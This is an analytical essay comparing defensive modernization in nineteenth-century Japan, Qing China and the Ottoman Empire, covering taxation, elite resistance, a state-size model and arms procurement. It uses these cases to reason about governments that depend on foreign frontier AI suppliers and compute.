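# Defensive modernization in Japan, Qing China and the Ottoman Empire, and what it suggests for states that rely on foreign frontier AI

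## Three states that fell behind, and the states that now rely on foreign AI

Defensive modernization is state-led reform meant to resist stronger foreign powers, and it usually starts with the armed forces. Three of the best-known cases are from the nineteenth century: Japan, China under the Qing dynasty (1644–1912), and the Ottoman Empire, which governed Anatolia, most of the Arab lands and, early in the century, much of south-eastern Europe. Each went through a technology shock, the sudden discovery that a rival's technology had made its defences inadequate. Each then bought foreign weapons, hired foreigners to teach its forces to use them, sent students abroad and rebuilt parts of its government around the new army and navy.

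By 1914 Japan had ended the treaties that limited its courts and customs duties, had defeated China and Russia in war, and ruled colonies. China and the Ottoman Empire had arsenals, railways, modern schools and some good regiments, but foreign officials controlled part of their taxes, foreign courts had jurisdiction over foreign residents, and the heaviest weapons came from yards abroad.

Nearly every government that wants the most capable artificial intelligence for its own security must now get it from a company in the United States or China. Such a government faces several of the tasks that ministers in Tokyo, Beijing and Istanbul faced: agreeing on what to change, acquiring the technology, learning to use it, paying for it, and bargaining with suppliers who may one day stop supplying it. Language models are very different from warships, so how much governments can learn from the older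 experience is an open question.

### What changed in weapons and industry

Around 1800, European and Asian military equipment still had much in common. Ships were wooden and moved by wind or oar, cannon had smooth barrels, and infantry loaded muskets from the muzzle. European armies drilled harder and European foundries cast better guns, but skilled craftsmen elsewhere could copy most of the European equipment they saw.

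A steamship could move against wind and current, so a fleet could go up a river and choose where to fight. The *Nemesis*, an iron steamer that belonged to the British East India Company, did this on the Pearl River near Canton in 1841, towing sailing warships into position and shelling forts from shallow water. Iron also allowed bigger hulls. From 1859 European navies added armour plate, partly because Russian guns firing explosive shells had destroyed a squadron of wooden Ottoman ships at Sinop, on the Black Sea, in 1853.

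Rifling, the spiral grooves inside a barrel, did something similar for guns by spinning the projectile. The spin keeps a long, pointed shell or bullet steady in flight, so it travels farther and lands closer to its target. Railways let a government move an army in days instead of the weeks it took to march.

A good gunsmith could copy a musket by taking one apart. Copying a rifled breech-loader required precise machine tools and steel of even quality, and building an armoured steamer required rolling mills, boiler-makers, coal and trained engineers. These newer weapons depended on industries that kept advancing. An ironclad of the 1860s was obsolete by the 1880s, so a state that bought one gained a few years of security and then had to buy again.

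### The three states to 1914

**China.** Before 1839 every major invasion of China had come from the north, and the Qing state was strongest there, as Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng (2018) point out in *Geopolitics and Asia's little divergence*. Britain attacked from the sea, in the south. After its defeat China gave up Hong Kong and opened Shanghai and other ports to foreign trade and residence. In later treaties it also gave up the right to set its own customs duties (tariff autonomy) and granted foreigners in China the right to be tried under their own country's law (extraterritoriality). Russia pressed by land at the same time. In 1858, with an Anglo-French force already attacking, China ceded some 600,000 square kilometres to Russia to avoid a war on two fronts.

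Qing China responded with the Self-Strengthening Movement, a programme that built arsenals, shipyards, military academies and foreign-language schools, and later mines, telegraphs, cotton mills and steamship companies. Provincial officials ran much of it. It had limited reach beyond military technology. For example, the country's first working railway, 14.5 kilometres long, was dismantled in 1877 amid local unrest. The dynasty did not broadly reform government, schooling and the army until its last decade.

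- 1839–42: Britain defeats China in the First Opium War.
- 1850–64: The Taiping Rebellion sweeps southern China.
- 1856–60: Britain and France win the Second Opium War.
- 1861–95: Self-Strengthening Movement.
- 1894–95: Japan defeats China, takes Taiwan and exacts a huge indemnity.
- 1899–1901: Boxer Rebellion; eight powers invade north China.
- 1901: The court announces the "New Policies", on Japanese lines.
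- 1911–12: Provinces declare independence, the dynasty falls and a republic replaces it.

**Japan.** In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry brought an American squadron into Edo Bay and demanded that Japan open its ports. The country had no national army or treasury. The shogun, its leading lord, ruled about 15 percent of the land directly, and some 260 domains held most of the rest, each with its own soldiers, taxes and laws. Japanese leaders knew what had happened to China, and the shogun's government gave way. In treaties over the following years, it made the same concessions China had made, including giving up control of the tariff and jurisdiction over foreigners.

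Two southern domains, Satsuma and Choshu, learned about naval gunnery when Western warships bombarded them. In 1868 they and their allies overthrew the shogunate in the name of the young Meiji emperor, in what became known as the Meiji Restoration. The victors had campaigned against the foreigners, but in office they expanded the programme of Westernization that the shogunate had begun. They abolished the domains and imposed a land tax, conscription and compulsory schooling on the whole country. Koyama and colleagues stress that peasants and samurai both rose against the reforms, and that the government suppressed the revolts by force.

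- 1853: Perry's squadron arrives.
- 1858: Japan signs unequal trade treaties with five Western powers.
- 1863–64: British, and then allied, ships bombard Satsuma and Choshu.
- 1868: Meiji Restoration.
- 1871–73: New currency, land tax, schools and conscription.
- 1877: The army defeats the Satsuma Rebellion, the last samurai rising.
- 1894–95: Japan defeats China.
- 1899: Extraterritoriality in Japan ends.
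- 1904–05: Japan defeats Russia.
- 1911: Japan recovers tariff autonomy.

**The Ottoman Empire.** Repeated defeats, rather than the events of a single year like 1853, showed the Ottomans that they had fallen behind European armies they had known for centuries. Aksan, in *Ottoman Military and Social Transformations 1760-1841*, counts six major wars with Russia between 1768 and 1878. In the 1790s, Sultan Selim III created the Nizam-i Cedid, or "New Order", an infantry corps with European drill and its own treasury. The Janissaries, the old standing infantry, saw the corps as a threat to their position and helped depose him in 1807. Mahmud II (1808–39) destroyed the Janissaries in 1826, introduced European regimental command and dress, and ordered a census. According to Aksan, he distrusted foreigners and took remarkably little advice from them, relying instead on his own elites and on diplomats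 and students he had sent abroad.

A generation of legal and administrative reform followed, known as the Tanzimat ("reordering"). It opened with the Gülhane Decree of 1839, which promised equality to subjects of every religion and extended the duty of military service. Foreign privileges were older in the empire than in East Asia. Earlier sultans, negotiating from a position of strength, had given European merchants the right to their own courts in grants known as the capitulations, but by the nineteenth century the Ottomans could no longer revoke them. An 1838 convention with Britain also limited the government's freedom to set customs duties.

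- 1768–74: Russia wins the first of the six wars.
- 1790s–1807: Nizam-i Cedid.
- 1826: Mahmud II abolishes the Janissaries.
- 1839–76: Tanzimat.
- 1853–56: Crimean War, with Britain and France as allies; foreign borrowing begins.
- 1875: The government defaults on part of its debt.
- 1877–78: Russia wins again.
- 1881: Foreign creditors gain a permanent administration inside the empire.
- 1908: The Young Turk revolution restores the constitution of 1876.
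- 1912–13: The empire loses most of its remaining European land in the Balkan Wars.

Comparing these dates makes Japan look like the winner of a race, and some historians object to that picture. Smith, in *Reflections on the Comparative Study of Modernization in China and Japan*, discusses the historian Paul Cohen's warning that the two countries "did not start out at the same point", and that China's changes make more sense against China's own past. Smith accepts this but adds that Li Hongzhang, the official behind much of self-strengthening, was measuring China against Japan as early as 1872 and had to sign the peace with Japan in 1895. A state whose security is at stake has to compare itself with its rivals. But the state that came out ahead did not necessarily have better policies, because it may have had an easier start.

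### What the term covers

Historians of several regions have used the phrase "defensive modernization", and its origin is hard to trace to one person. In American social science, Robert Ward and Dankwart Rustow edited *Political Modernization in Japan and Turkey* in 1964 and concluded, in Esenbel's (2006) paraphrase in *Editor's introduction*, that both countries had achieved "successful defensive modernization against the specter of colonization". In German scholarship, Hans-Ulrich Wehler put the phrase in the subtitle of the first volume of his history of German society, referring to the reforms that German states made under pressure from Napoleon. *Defensive modernization in Germany and in the Habsburg Empire* (Wegner, 2015) applies it to Austria too. Aksan prefers "defensive developmentalism" for the Ottomans.

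Critics such as John Dower charged the American scholars of the 1960s with holding Japan up as a model of orderly, non-communist development and passing over the poverty of its peasants, the suppression of its labour movement and its aggression in Asia. That is a fair objection to the word "successful". It is a weaker objection to the term "defensive modernization" when the term describes only who led the reform and why. In that sense China and the Ottoman Empire also modernized defensively, whatever the results.

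Defensive modernization differs from both colonial reform and ordinary industrialization. In colonial reform, the ruling power is foreign and modernizes for its own purposes. British India in 1914 had far more railway than Japan, China and the Ottoman Empire combined, but the government that had sponsored it answered to London. Ordinary industrialization differs in its motive. Lancashire mill owners installed steam engines to make money and didn't need the government to urge them to do so for the sake of national survival. Defensive modernization may also produce a great deal of industry, but the state wants it as a means to independence.

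"Defensive" describes only why these states began to modernize. According to Aksan, Mahmud II's new army was far better at crushing rebellions at home than at protecting the frontier. Japan went on to annex Korea in 1910.

### Five questions about autonomy

Autonomy here means a state's ability to decide, pay for and carry out its own policy without another state's permission. Dependence means reliance on a foreign supplier, lender or official whose withdrawal would do more harm than the state could readily bear. A navy that buys its ships abroad is dependent if losing its supplier would leave it without a fleet, but not if it can switch to another yard or build the next ship at home.

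Five questions make the idea specific enough to compare cases:

1. Who can cut off supply?
2. Who can repair and replace the equipment?
3. Who controls the revenue?
4. Whose law applies?
5. Who decides how the technology is used?

The table gives short answers for 1914. The Qing dynasty had fallen two years earlier, so the Chinese column describes the republic that inherited its treaties and debts.

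| | Japan | China | Ottoman Empire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | Mostly domestic for arms; foreign for some raw materials and designs | Foreign makers of warships and heavy guns | Foreign makers of warships and heavy guns; Britain seized two finished battleships in August |
| Repair and replacement | Own arsenals and yards, up to battlecruisers | Own arsenals for rifles and lighter guns | Own workshops for small items; British firms under contract to run the naval docks |
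| Revenue | Own government, with large foreign debts | Tariff bound by treaty; foreigners head the customs and help run the salt tax | Tariff changes need foreign consent; a creditors' council collects several taxes |
| Law | Japanese law for everyone since 1899 | Consular courts for nationals of the treaty powers | Consular courts, until the government renounced the capitulations in September |
| Use | Tokyo | Beijing and provincial commanders; foreign troops guard the route from Beijing to the sea | Istanbul, with German officers in senior army posts |

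Japan also depended on foreign money and expertise. It had paid for much of the war with Russia by selling bonds in London and New York, and its newest battlecruiser was a British design. But unlike in Qing China and the Ottoman Empire, no single foreign government or lender could stop Japan's policy by withdrawing support.

A state can also have control in one of these areas and lack it in another. The Ottoman government had lost control of important revenues by 1914 and could not replace a lost battleship, yet a handful of its own ministers took the empire into the First World War that autumn. China could make a serviceable rifle but could not raise its own import duties. A single score for "autonomy" would hide these differences, which a government needs to see when choosing where to spend scarce money.

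### Frontier AI and the states that produce it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write, program, analyse and carry out long tasks across many fields. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, name Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, SpaceXAI's Grok and Google's Gemini as examples. They call the United States and China "producer states" and everyone else, to varying degrees, "dependent states". Here, a producer state is one that hosts developers of frontier AI, and a dependent state is one that does not.

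Companies outside the United States and China also build general-purpose models, so identifying the states that rely on foreign frontier AI requires a definition of "frontier". *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses the definition in a Californian statute, which counts a model as frontier if its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. On estimates available in July 2026, France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere both fell below that threshold. The amount of computation used in training is only a proxy for capability, but model rankings show a similar divide. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index that the Center for a New American Security in Washington updated in August 2026, finds that American and Chinese companies developed virtually all of the world's top-ranked models.

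Developers need computing power, or "compute", from specialised chips both to train a model and to run it for users. CNAS puts 90 percent of the compute for frontier AI in the two producer states, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the split as 75 percent American and 15 percent Chinese. The 90 percent figure is widely cited but getting old, since it rests on data from June 2025. The research group Epoch AI has since used customs and production records to trace where the chips went. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026 that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on these data, gives the American share for the first half of 2026 alone as 78 percent. It adds that China holds about 18 percent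 of the world's AI chips by number, many of them less powerful ones.

So the two countries are much less equal than "producer states" suggests, and about 18 percent of compute is located outside both. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Chinese companies just over 5 percent. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad. Since the American companies run data centres in many countries, a chip located in a dependent state may still have a foreign owner. Even OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the compute they use, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026).

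Both producer states also rely on foreign suppliers for parts of the chip industry, above all on factories in Taiwan and on advanced lithography, the process that prints circuits onto silicon. The dependent states are aware of their reliance on foreign AI. CNAS (2026) counted 16 governments with "sovereign AI" projects in 2023, meaning publicly funded efforts to build national computing capacity, models or datasets. By mid-2026, 67 countries and the European Union had such projects.

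Security agencies want frontier AI mainly for cyber defence, because attackers can use it too. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in a joint British and American government assessment of July 2026, the strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, got all the way through a simulated corporate network in six or seven out of ten attempts. The same task takes a human expert about twenty hours. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre holds that defenders will succeed only if they adopt AI at least as quickly as their adversaries do. Most dependent states use these models over the internet, on machines that the supplier or a cloud company runs, so access can end overnight, as it did in June 2026 when an American export order led Anthropic to disable its two most advanced models worldwide.

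## Agreeing on reform and building a state able to carry it out

A nineteenth-century government that wanted modern defences needed leaders who accepted that its existing defences were inadequate, and officials, tax collectors and soldiers who would carry out its orders far from the capital. Japan had both by the early 1870s. Qing China and the Ottoman Empire also had capable reformers, some in very high office, but for decades these reformers could not get the rest of the state to follow.

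### Seeing the gap

One explanation for China's slow response is that it had been the strongest state in East Asia for centuries. *Best Practices and Elite Belief* (Haym and Motin, 2025) argues that long dominance embeds a state's old practices, because everyone in power credits them with its success. This "embeddedness" delays reform in two ways. Rulers notice the gap late because they expect the foreigners' advantage to pass. When they finally order changes, officials and other elites resist, some out of pride in the old ways and some because their livelihoods depend on them. Old practices are less embedded in a state that has long been weak. In this theory, reform goes quickly only where the leaders believe in it and the elite backs them. Any other combination brings weak reform, no reform or collapse.

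Haym and Motin argue that by 1860 East Asian governments had every reason to see that they now belonged to the same competitive system as the European powers. In 1868 Japan's new rulers had the emperor declare that "knowledge shall be sought throughout the world", and they began to reorganise the government. In Beijing during the 1860s, the dominant conservative view was that China could beat the Europeans if it really wished and had lost only because it had held back. The Empress Dowager Cixi, who dominated the court from 1861, bought weapons but did not allow railway development until 1889. Her nephew, the Guangxu Emperor, announced sweeping reforms in 1898, but a conservative coup ended them after about a hundred days. Cixi called for thorough reform only in 1901, while foreign armies were occupying Beijing.

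The delay was about forty years in China and less than ten in Japan. But Haym and Motin identify embeddedness mainly by the resistance of leaders and elites, which is also what they set out to explain. A state's earlier rank is better evidence because a historian can establish it independently of that resistance, but two countries are too few to show that rank caused the difference in delay. The Ottoman Empire, which besieged Vienna in 1529 and 1683, is a useful third case.

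Haym and Motin suggest that their theory also covers the Ottomans, but Ottoman reform began too early to fit their account. In their sketch, past military glory kept Ottoman leaders complacent until Russia defeated them in 1828–29, and the Tanzimat reforms followed in 1839. However, Selim III began his military reforms in 1792, and Mahmud II destroyed the Janissaries in 1826, two years before that war began.

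Kadercan (2014), in *Strong Armies, Slow Adaptation*, argues that Ottoman rulers saw the problem long before they could act on it, and that the Janissaries stopped them. In 1622 the corps turned on Osman II over reforms he had not yet begun, and the revolt ended in his murder. After the defeats of 1683–99, a reforming minister cut the active Janissaries from 70,000 to 34,000. He lost his post in 1702, and within months the corps was back above 53,000. In the 1730s a French officer in Ottoman service trained a corps of bombardiers on European lines. Mahmud I wanted to expand it to 10,000 men, but Janissary resistance kept it at 300. Selim's new infantry reached 25,000 men before the revolt of 1807, after which the Janissaries obtained a ruling from the religious authorities that such reforms broke religious law.

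The corps owed this power to how earlier sultans had designed it. To produce loyal and cohesive troops, they had recruited boys with no ties outside the corps, housed them together in barracks and promoted officers from the ranks. The troops were cohesive, and most of them lived in the capital, where they could help decide which prince would rule. By the later eighteenth century the payroll listed some 400,000 Janissaries, of whom perhaps 20,000 to 50,000 could fight, and people traded their pay tickets like bonds. A sultan who reformed the army therefore threatened the income of a large part of the urban population. Mahmud II succeeded in 1826 because the corps had by then split into factions, and because he won over the senior clergy and the residents of Istanbul before ordering his artillery to fire on the barracks.

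The Ottoman record supports only half of Haym and Motin's theory. Elite resistance mattered a great deal, but rulers had recognised the gap generations before they overcame it, and the elites who resisted were defending their pay and privileges at least as much as a belief in old methods.

Something similar may be true of China. Smith argues that the Manchus, the conquering people who founded the Qing dynasty, cared more about internal control than external defence. Their rule rested on a system of military checks and balances, which included hereditary Manchu garrisons called banners, and thorough military reform would have upset that system. The court took its first concrete steps to dismantle the banners only in 1907 and soon reversed them. On this reading, the court's caution was rational because its first concern was to stay in power.

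Senior Chinese officials also disagreed about where the danger lay. In what historians call the great policy debate of 1874, they argued over whether to prioritize the land frontier or the coast. Russia had occupied the Ili valley in the far north-west in 1871, and a Muslim ruler, Yaqub Beg, held most of the rest of Xinjiang. Then in 1874 Japan landed troops on Taiwan. Li Hongzhang wanted to give up the reconquest of Xinjiang and spend the money on a navy. Zuo Zongtang, the general who was to lead the western campaign, answered that if China abandoned Xinjiang, Russia would soon threaten Mongolia and the approaches to Beijing. The court backed Zuo, who had retaken most of the region by 1878. It also promised Li naval funds, but the provinces never paid them in full. Both men took foreign power seriously. By the 1880s, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves*, they also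 spoke of the need to learn the science behind foreign weapons, but had trouble turning that into wider change.

In December 1871 the court noble Iwakura Tomomi left for the United States and Europe with about a hundred officials and students, including Okubo Toshimichi and Kido Koin, two of the most powerful men in Japan's government. They toured factories, schools, parliaments and arsenals for almost two years. They failed to get the unequal treaties revised, one of their aims, and came home convinced that Japan had to develop before it could challenge anyone.

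The government had already shown its will to reform by abolishing the domains before the Iwakura Mission sailed. The mission mainly affected the government's priorities. The ministers who had stayed behind, led by Saigo Takamori, were planning to invade Korea. Okubo argued that a war might bring in the Western powers, and he and Iwakura had the plan cancelled in October 1873. As Haym and Motin acknowledge, Japan's elite was hardly united at this point, but Saigo and his allies resigned from the government after losing the argument.

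Chinese officials who brought home similar impressions had a harder time. Guo Songtao, who became China's first resident minister in London in 1877, sent back a journal that praised much of what he saw. Conservatives were so outraged that the court ordered the printing blocks destroyed. The Qing dynasty did not send high officials on a comparable tour until 1905.

### Taking control of taxes and soldiers

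Individual policymakers across Asia, including Li Hongzhang, wanted to develop their countries. Koyama (2020), reviewing a book on the Japanese state by the historian Peer Vries, therefore objects to Vries's claim that the state in Japan "wanted" development. Koyama thinks the more important question is whether policymakers could gain power and then overcome or win over the people who profited from existing arrangements.

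In Japan those people were mainly the lords of the domains and their samurai, the hereditary warriors who lived on stipends. In 1869 the lords handed their land and population registers to the emperor and stayed on as governors. In August 1871, after bringing several thousand troops from friendly domains to Tokyo, the government abolished the domains and replaced them with prefectures under governors it appointed. It also made the change easy for the lords to accept. They kept a tenth of their domain's revenue as personal income, and the government took over their debts, which was a good bargain for the many who had been close to bankruptcy.

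The new government could now tax and recruit across the whole country. In 1873 it introduced conscription, which ended the samurai's monopoly on bearing arms. A land tax the same year replaced a patchwork of levies that villages had mostly paid in rice. Each owner now owed 3 percent of the land's assessed value, in money, which gave the state a steady income that it could later borrow against. Haym and Motin point out that village headmen had often led tax protests, and that the village lost its role as a bargaining unit once the government taxed owners individually.

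In 1873 and 1874, peasants rose against the land tax, conscription and compulsory schooling. In some prefectures a rumour spread that officials were draining people's blood and sending it down the new telegraph wires to foreigners who drank it. As many as 100,000 farmers joined some of the risings of that decade. The government crushed them and often executed the ringleaders, but it also cut the land tax to 2.5 percent in 1877. In 1880 it reduced compulsory schooling from a planned eight years to three, because farmers needed their children's labour. Koyama and colleagues see this combination of force and adjustment as the mark of a strong state. The conscript army's victory over Saigo's samurai in 1877 left the government in control of organised violence in Japan.

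Japan's population was already used to paying taxes when the Meiji reformers took power. *Asia's Little Divergence* (Sng and Moriguchi 2014) compares tax revenue in Japan and China before 1850 and finds that the shogun took a far larger share of income from his own domain than the Qing emperor took from China. Other Japanese lords generally took more per head than the shogun did. Many domains had effective tax administrations, so Haym and Motin's term for Tokugawa Japan, a "medieval-like state", fits its central government better than those domains. When the Meiji government abolished the domains, it brought their tax administrations under one treasury.

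| | What the estimate counts | Share of income |
|---|---|---|
| Shogun's own domain, about 1840 | Land tax only | Over 15 percent |
| Qing China, about 1840 | Land tax, salt tax, customs and smaller taxes | At most 2 percent |
| Ottoman Empire, 1500s to 1700s | Cash that reached the central treasury | Probably below 4 percent |

The Ottoman estimate comes from *Ottoman State Finances in European Perspective, 1500–1914* (Karaman and Pamuk, 2010), which uses a different method, so only large differences in the table mean much. Sng and Moriguchi value income at bare subsistence, which makes both of their percentages too high but leaves the gap between them intact.

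Sng and Moriguchi argue that China taxed lightly because it was too large for the emperor to monitor his officials. China proper was twelve times the size of Japan, and an urgent dispatch took up to ten days to travel the thousand kilometres from Beijing to Shanghai. The emperor had to assume that officials he could not watch would extort money from taxpayers, and adding heavy taxes of his own would have risked a revolt, so he kept taxes low and the government small. Growth made the problem worse because it gave officials more to take, and Qing revenue shrank after 1750 even as the population grew. Many historians have instead credited a Confucian ideal of benevolent rule or the absence of rival states to fight, but Sng and Moriguchi reply that Tokugawa Japan had the same ideal and was also at peace.

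The Taiping Rebellion then moved money and soldiers away from the centre. The regular forces could not contain the rebels, so in the 1850s the court let provincial officials raise their own armies and fund them with the *lijin*, a tax on goods in transit. The provinces collected this tax and kept most of it. After the war they also sent Beijing an agreed sum from other taxes each year and kept the surplus. The arrangement worked well as an emergency measure, saving the dynasty and giving China its first modern arsenals and shipyards.

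It was much less suited to national defence. The Fuzhou shipyard depended on improvised local funding. Separate commissioners ran the northern and southern fleets, and when France destroyed the Fujian squadron in 1884, the northern ships stayed away. Ten years later the northern fleet fought Japan with almost no help from the south. The court did not trust the provincial leaders it depended on. It kept the final say on important matters and let conservative scholars attack reformers who grew too prominent. Li Hongzhang wrote privately that when he looked in the mirror he saw a man in grave danger.

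The Qing court knew little about its own country's finances. Koyama and colleagues cite figures showing that the state's reported silver income rose from 105 million taels in 1903 to 235 million in 1908, largely because the provinces, expecting a fiscal reform, declared revenue they had not reported before. Even the higher sum was little more than half a tael, or roughly 20 grams of silver, per person in a population of over 400 million. When the court tried to build a modern state after 1901, some of its measures further weakened its control. In 1905 it abolished the civil service examinations, which Haym and Motin note were one of its few means of influencing provincial elites. It also created provincial assemblies, which helped lead the secessions of 1911.

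The Ottoman government moved in the opposite direction, from a weak centre to a stronger one. It had long relied on tax farming, in which a private bidder pays the treasury for the right to collect a tax and keeps what he collects. From the 1690s it sold many of these rights for life in return for a large advance payment, which was in effect an expensive way to borrow. Karaman and Pamuk report an estimate that in the eighteenth century only a third of net tax receipts reached the treasury, while tax farmers, financiers and high officials shared the rest. For most of the period from 1500 to 1800, the treasury's yearly cash income per head was less than an unskilled building worker in Istanbul earned in two days.

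After 1826 Mahmud II had an army he could use against provincial notables, who had collected taxes and kept their own armed followings. In 1831 his government surveyed the land and revoked the last land grants to cavalrymen. In 1839 the government tried to abolish tax farming. Revenue collapsed because the state had too few provincial officials to collect the taxes itself, and it had to bring back the tax farmers. After that, it gradually reduced their share.

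Measured in silver, Ottoman central revenue grew more than fifteenfold between the 1780s and the First World War. Silver lost over half its value against gold after 1870, so the real increase was much smaller, but revenue per head also rose sharply by other measures. The empire still fell behind, because most European states were centralizing too and their economies were growing faster. Karaman and Pamuk doubt that representative institutions contributed much to the Ottoman gains, since the empire had a parliament only briefly before 1908. They credit a modern army, new methods of administration and railways.

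### A model of size and two fronts

Koyama and colleagues offer an explanation of the contrast between China and Japan that depends on a country's size and the number of directions from which enemies threaten it, rather than on attitudes.

Their model treats a country as a line of length *L*, with taxpayers spread evenly along it and an enemy at each end. An attack has strength *T* at the frontier and loses α for each unit of distance inland. The government builds state capacity *M*, its power to tax, command and defend, at a single base, and this capacity weakens by β for each unit of distance from the base. The population will revolt if an undefended strip is longer than δ, so the government has to stop each attack within δ of the frontier. The cost of capacity rises with the square of *M*, and each base also has a fixed cost.

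Suppose that both threats have strength 10, that α and β are 1 and that δ is 0.5. An attack that has come 0.5 inland still has strength 9.5, so the government needs capacity of 9.5 at that spot. A base that must face both ways sits in the middle of the country, at a distance of *L*/2 − 0.5 from the spot. To deliver 9.5 there, it needs capacity of 9.5 + (*L*/2 − 0.5), which is 9 + *L*/2. The general formula for threats *T*₁ and *T*₂ is

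*M* = (*T*₁ + *T*₂)/2 + β*L*/2 − (α + β)δ

A territory of length 2 therefore needs a capacity of 10, and one of length 8 needs 13, but the longer territory has four times as many taxpayers. If cost is the square of capacity, the small state pays 100, or 50 per unit of population, and the large one pays 169, or about 21 per unit. So this formula alone cannot explain why a large state would struggle. With these numbers, the cost per unit of population keeps falling until the territory reaches length 18.

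The large state's difficulty appears when the model allows two authorities to divide the country, each with a base just behind its own frontier. Each needs a capacity of only 9.5, however long the country is, and their combined cost is 180.5.

| Length of territory | Capacity needed at one centre | Cost of one centre | Cost of two centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 100 | 180.5 |
| 8 | 13 | 169 | 180.5 |
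| 10 | 14 | 196 | 180.5 |
| 24 | 21 | 441 | 180.5 |

Leaving aside fixed costs, one centre is cheaper than two only up to a length of about 8.9. A country with enemies on both sides therefore saves money by uniting if it is small and by dividing the work if it is large. Japan united, and Qing China moved some way towards dividing the work.

Koyama and colleagues then extend the model to reform. Land surveys, new property rights and the suppression of bandits all create losers, and a government can overcome their resistance only where it has some presence. The model therefore assumes that an authority can reform only if its capacity is above zero everywhere in its territory. A single centre strong enough to hold both frontiers always meets this condition, but two authorities meet it only if the country is small enough. In the example, each has a capacity of 9.5 at a base 0.5 units from its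 frontier, and this capacity falls to zero 10 units from the frontier. If the country is longer than 20 units, neither authority governs the stretch in the middle.

At length 24, each authority would have to raise its capacity from 9.5 to 10.5 before it could reform. This would cost an extra 20, so it would do so only if it expected reform to bring in more than that. Two equally patriotic officials with different guesses about the benefits could then reach opposite conclusions, which is roughly what happened among Qing statesmen. In a compact state that has already built capacity everywhere, any gain makes reform worthwhile. Unlike the defence formula, the extension gives a reason why leaders in a large state might hesitate over reform even if they understood the threat as well as Japan's leaders did.

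In their own numerical example, Koyama and colleagues set China's length at 18, for its eighteen core provinces, and Japan's at 2, for its two main regions. They let state capacity fade much faster with distance. A divided Japan runs out of money once the threats exceed 1.6, while a united Japan can withstand threats up to 6.8. A centralized China that already has a strong enemy in the north goes bankrupt if a second threat above 1.6 appears on the coast. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured how fast state capacity faded with distance in 1860.

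The model has other limits, several of which its creators point out. It cannot predict who would win Japan's civil war, or whether a reform would work once adopted. China was so large that it had no obvious example to copy. The province of Jiangsu alone had 44 million people in 1850, when the United States had 23 million. The basic version also assumes that the two authorities do not compete. If the frontier authorities handed the empty middle to new authorities, the new ones would have little reason to help pay for defence, and a frontier authority that foresaw this would hesitate to give up the land. Being small does not always help either, since Korea and Vietnam were smaller than Japan and lost their independence.

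Koyama and colleagues mention the Ottoman Empire as another large state that struggled with reform under foreign pressure and then fell, but it is a harder case for the model than they allow. It had enemies on several sides and still centralized for most of a century, with rising revenue. The model can accommodate this if railways and the telegraph made distance matter less. In the example, if capacity faded by 0.25 per unit instead of 1, a single centre could defend a territory of length 24 at a cost of about 153, less than the cost of two centres. The empire was also shrinking as it lost outlying provinces. But if a new technology can reverse the model's result, size alone determines very little.

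### Who can order a government to adopt AI

None of these historians writes about AI, so any lesson about it is an inference from their cases. Seeing the need for reform is probably the easier part today. A government can learn that its cyber defences are out of date by having a frontier model attack a copy of its own network, without first losing a war. The spread of sovereign AI projects also suggests that many governments have noticed they are behind.

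Command is harder. A prime minister can tell ministries to use frontier AI for cyber defence, but many of the networks a state needs to protect belong to power companies, hospitals, banks and local councils. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre can advise these organisations but cannot compel them. In a federation, regional governments may run the police and the schools. Such a government resembles the Ottoman one in 1839, which had the authority to abolish tax farming but not the staff to replace it. Before announcing a programme, a government today would do well to establish who can order the change to each important network, who will pay for it and who can refuse it.

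Kadercan's history of the Janissaries is a reason to look closely at anyone who can refuse to go along with a reform. A contractor with years left on an agreement to maintain older software has an interest in finding fault with its replacement, and so does an agency whose budget depends on the size of its staff. But some objectors will be right. A security officer who refuses to connect a classified system to a foreign company's model may be protecting the state's autonomy. Reformers in Tokyo and Istanbul ended much of their opposition by force, so their example does little to help a government that has to tell sound objections from self-interested ones.

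The model gives no reason to expect the European Union to fail at adopting AI because of its size. It predicts division and hesitant reform in large territories when capacity fades with distance and threats arrive at separate frontiers, and neither assumption fits AI very well. An AI system in one data centre can serve Lisbon and Tallinn almost equally well, and if an American supplier withdrew its service from Europe, every member state would lose it on the same day. When distance matters little and everyone faces the same threat, a single centre has the advantage in the model because it pays the fixed costs only once.

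The Union's divisions are mainly legal. Its treaty leaves national security to the member states, so 27 governments decide separately which models their armies and intelligence services may use. In this respect it is more like Japan before 1871 than Qing China, though its members joined by choice and the Union cannot abolish them. The model's free-riding problem still applies. Member states could share a European-controlled fallback system that would take over if a foreign service stopped. Each would then have a reason to let the others pay for it, and they would have to agree beforehand whose networks it would protect first.

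## Choosing whether to buy, license or build

Japan, China and the Ottoman Empire all bought arms abroad and also ran their own arsenals and shipyards. A government that relied only on its own workshops risked having to fight before the workshops were ready, while one that only bought arms had to go back to foreign firms for every new model and many of its spare parts. Each government had to decide what to buy immediately, what to make at home and how fast to move from one to the other.

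### Yokosuka and the Japanese arsenals

In 1865 the shogunate hired François Léonce Verny, a French naval engineer in his twenties, to build a naval yard at Yokosuka, near the mouth of Edo Bay. The plan was to build an ironworks, docks and slipways within four years for 2.4 million dollars. The shogunate fell before Verny had finished, and the Meiji government took over the yard and its French staff. In 1875 Yokosuka launched its first warship, the *Seiki*, a wooden vessel of about 900 tons. The Royal Navy launched an ironclad of more than 10,000 tons the same year.

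Japan therefore bought its most important ships, but it often used a foreign order to learn how to build the next one. In the late 1880s the navy chose a French design for three cruisers of about 4,200 tons. A French yard built two of them and Yokosuka built the third, the *Hashidate*, which entered service in 1894. Twenty years later the navy did the same with battlecruisers. Vickers delivered the *Kongo* from England in 1913, and Japanese yards built its three sister ships.

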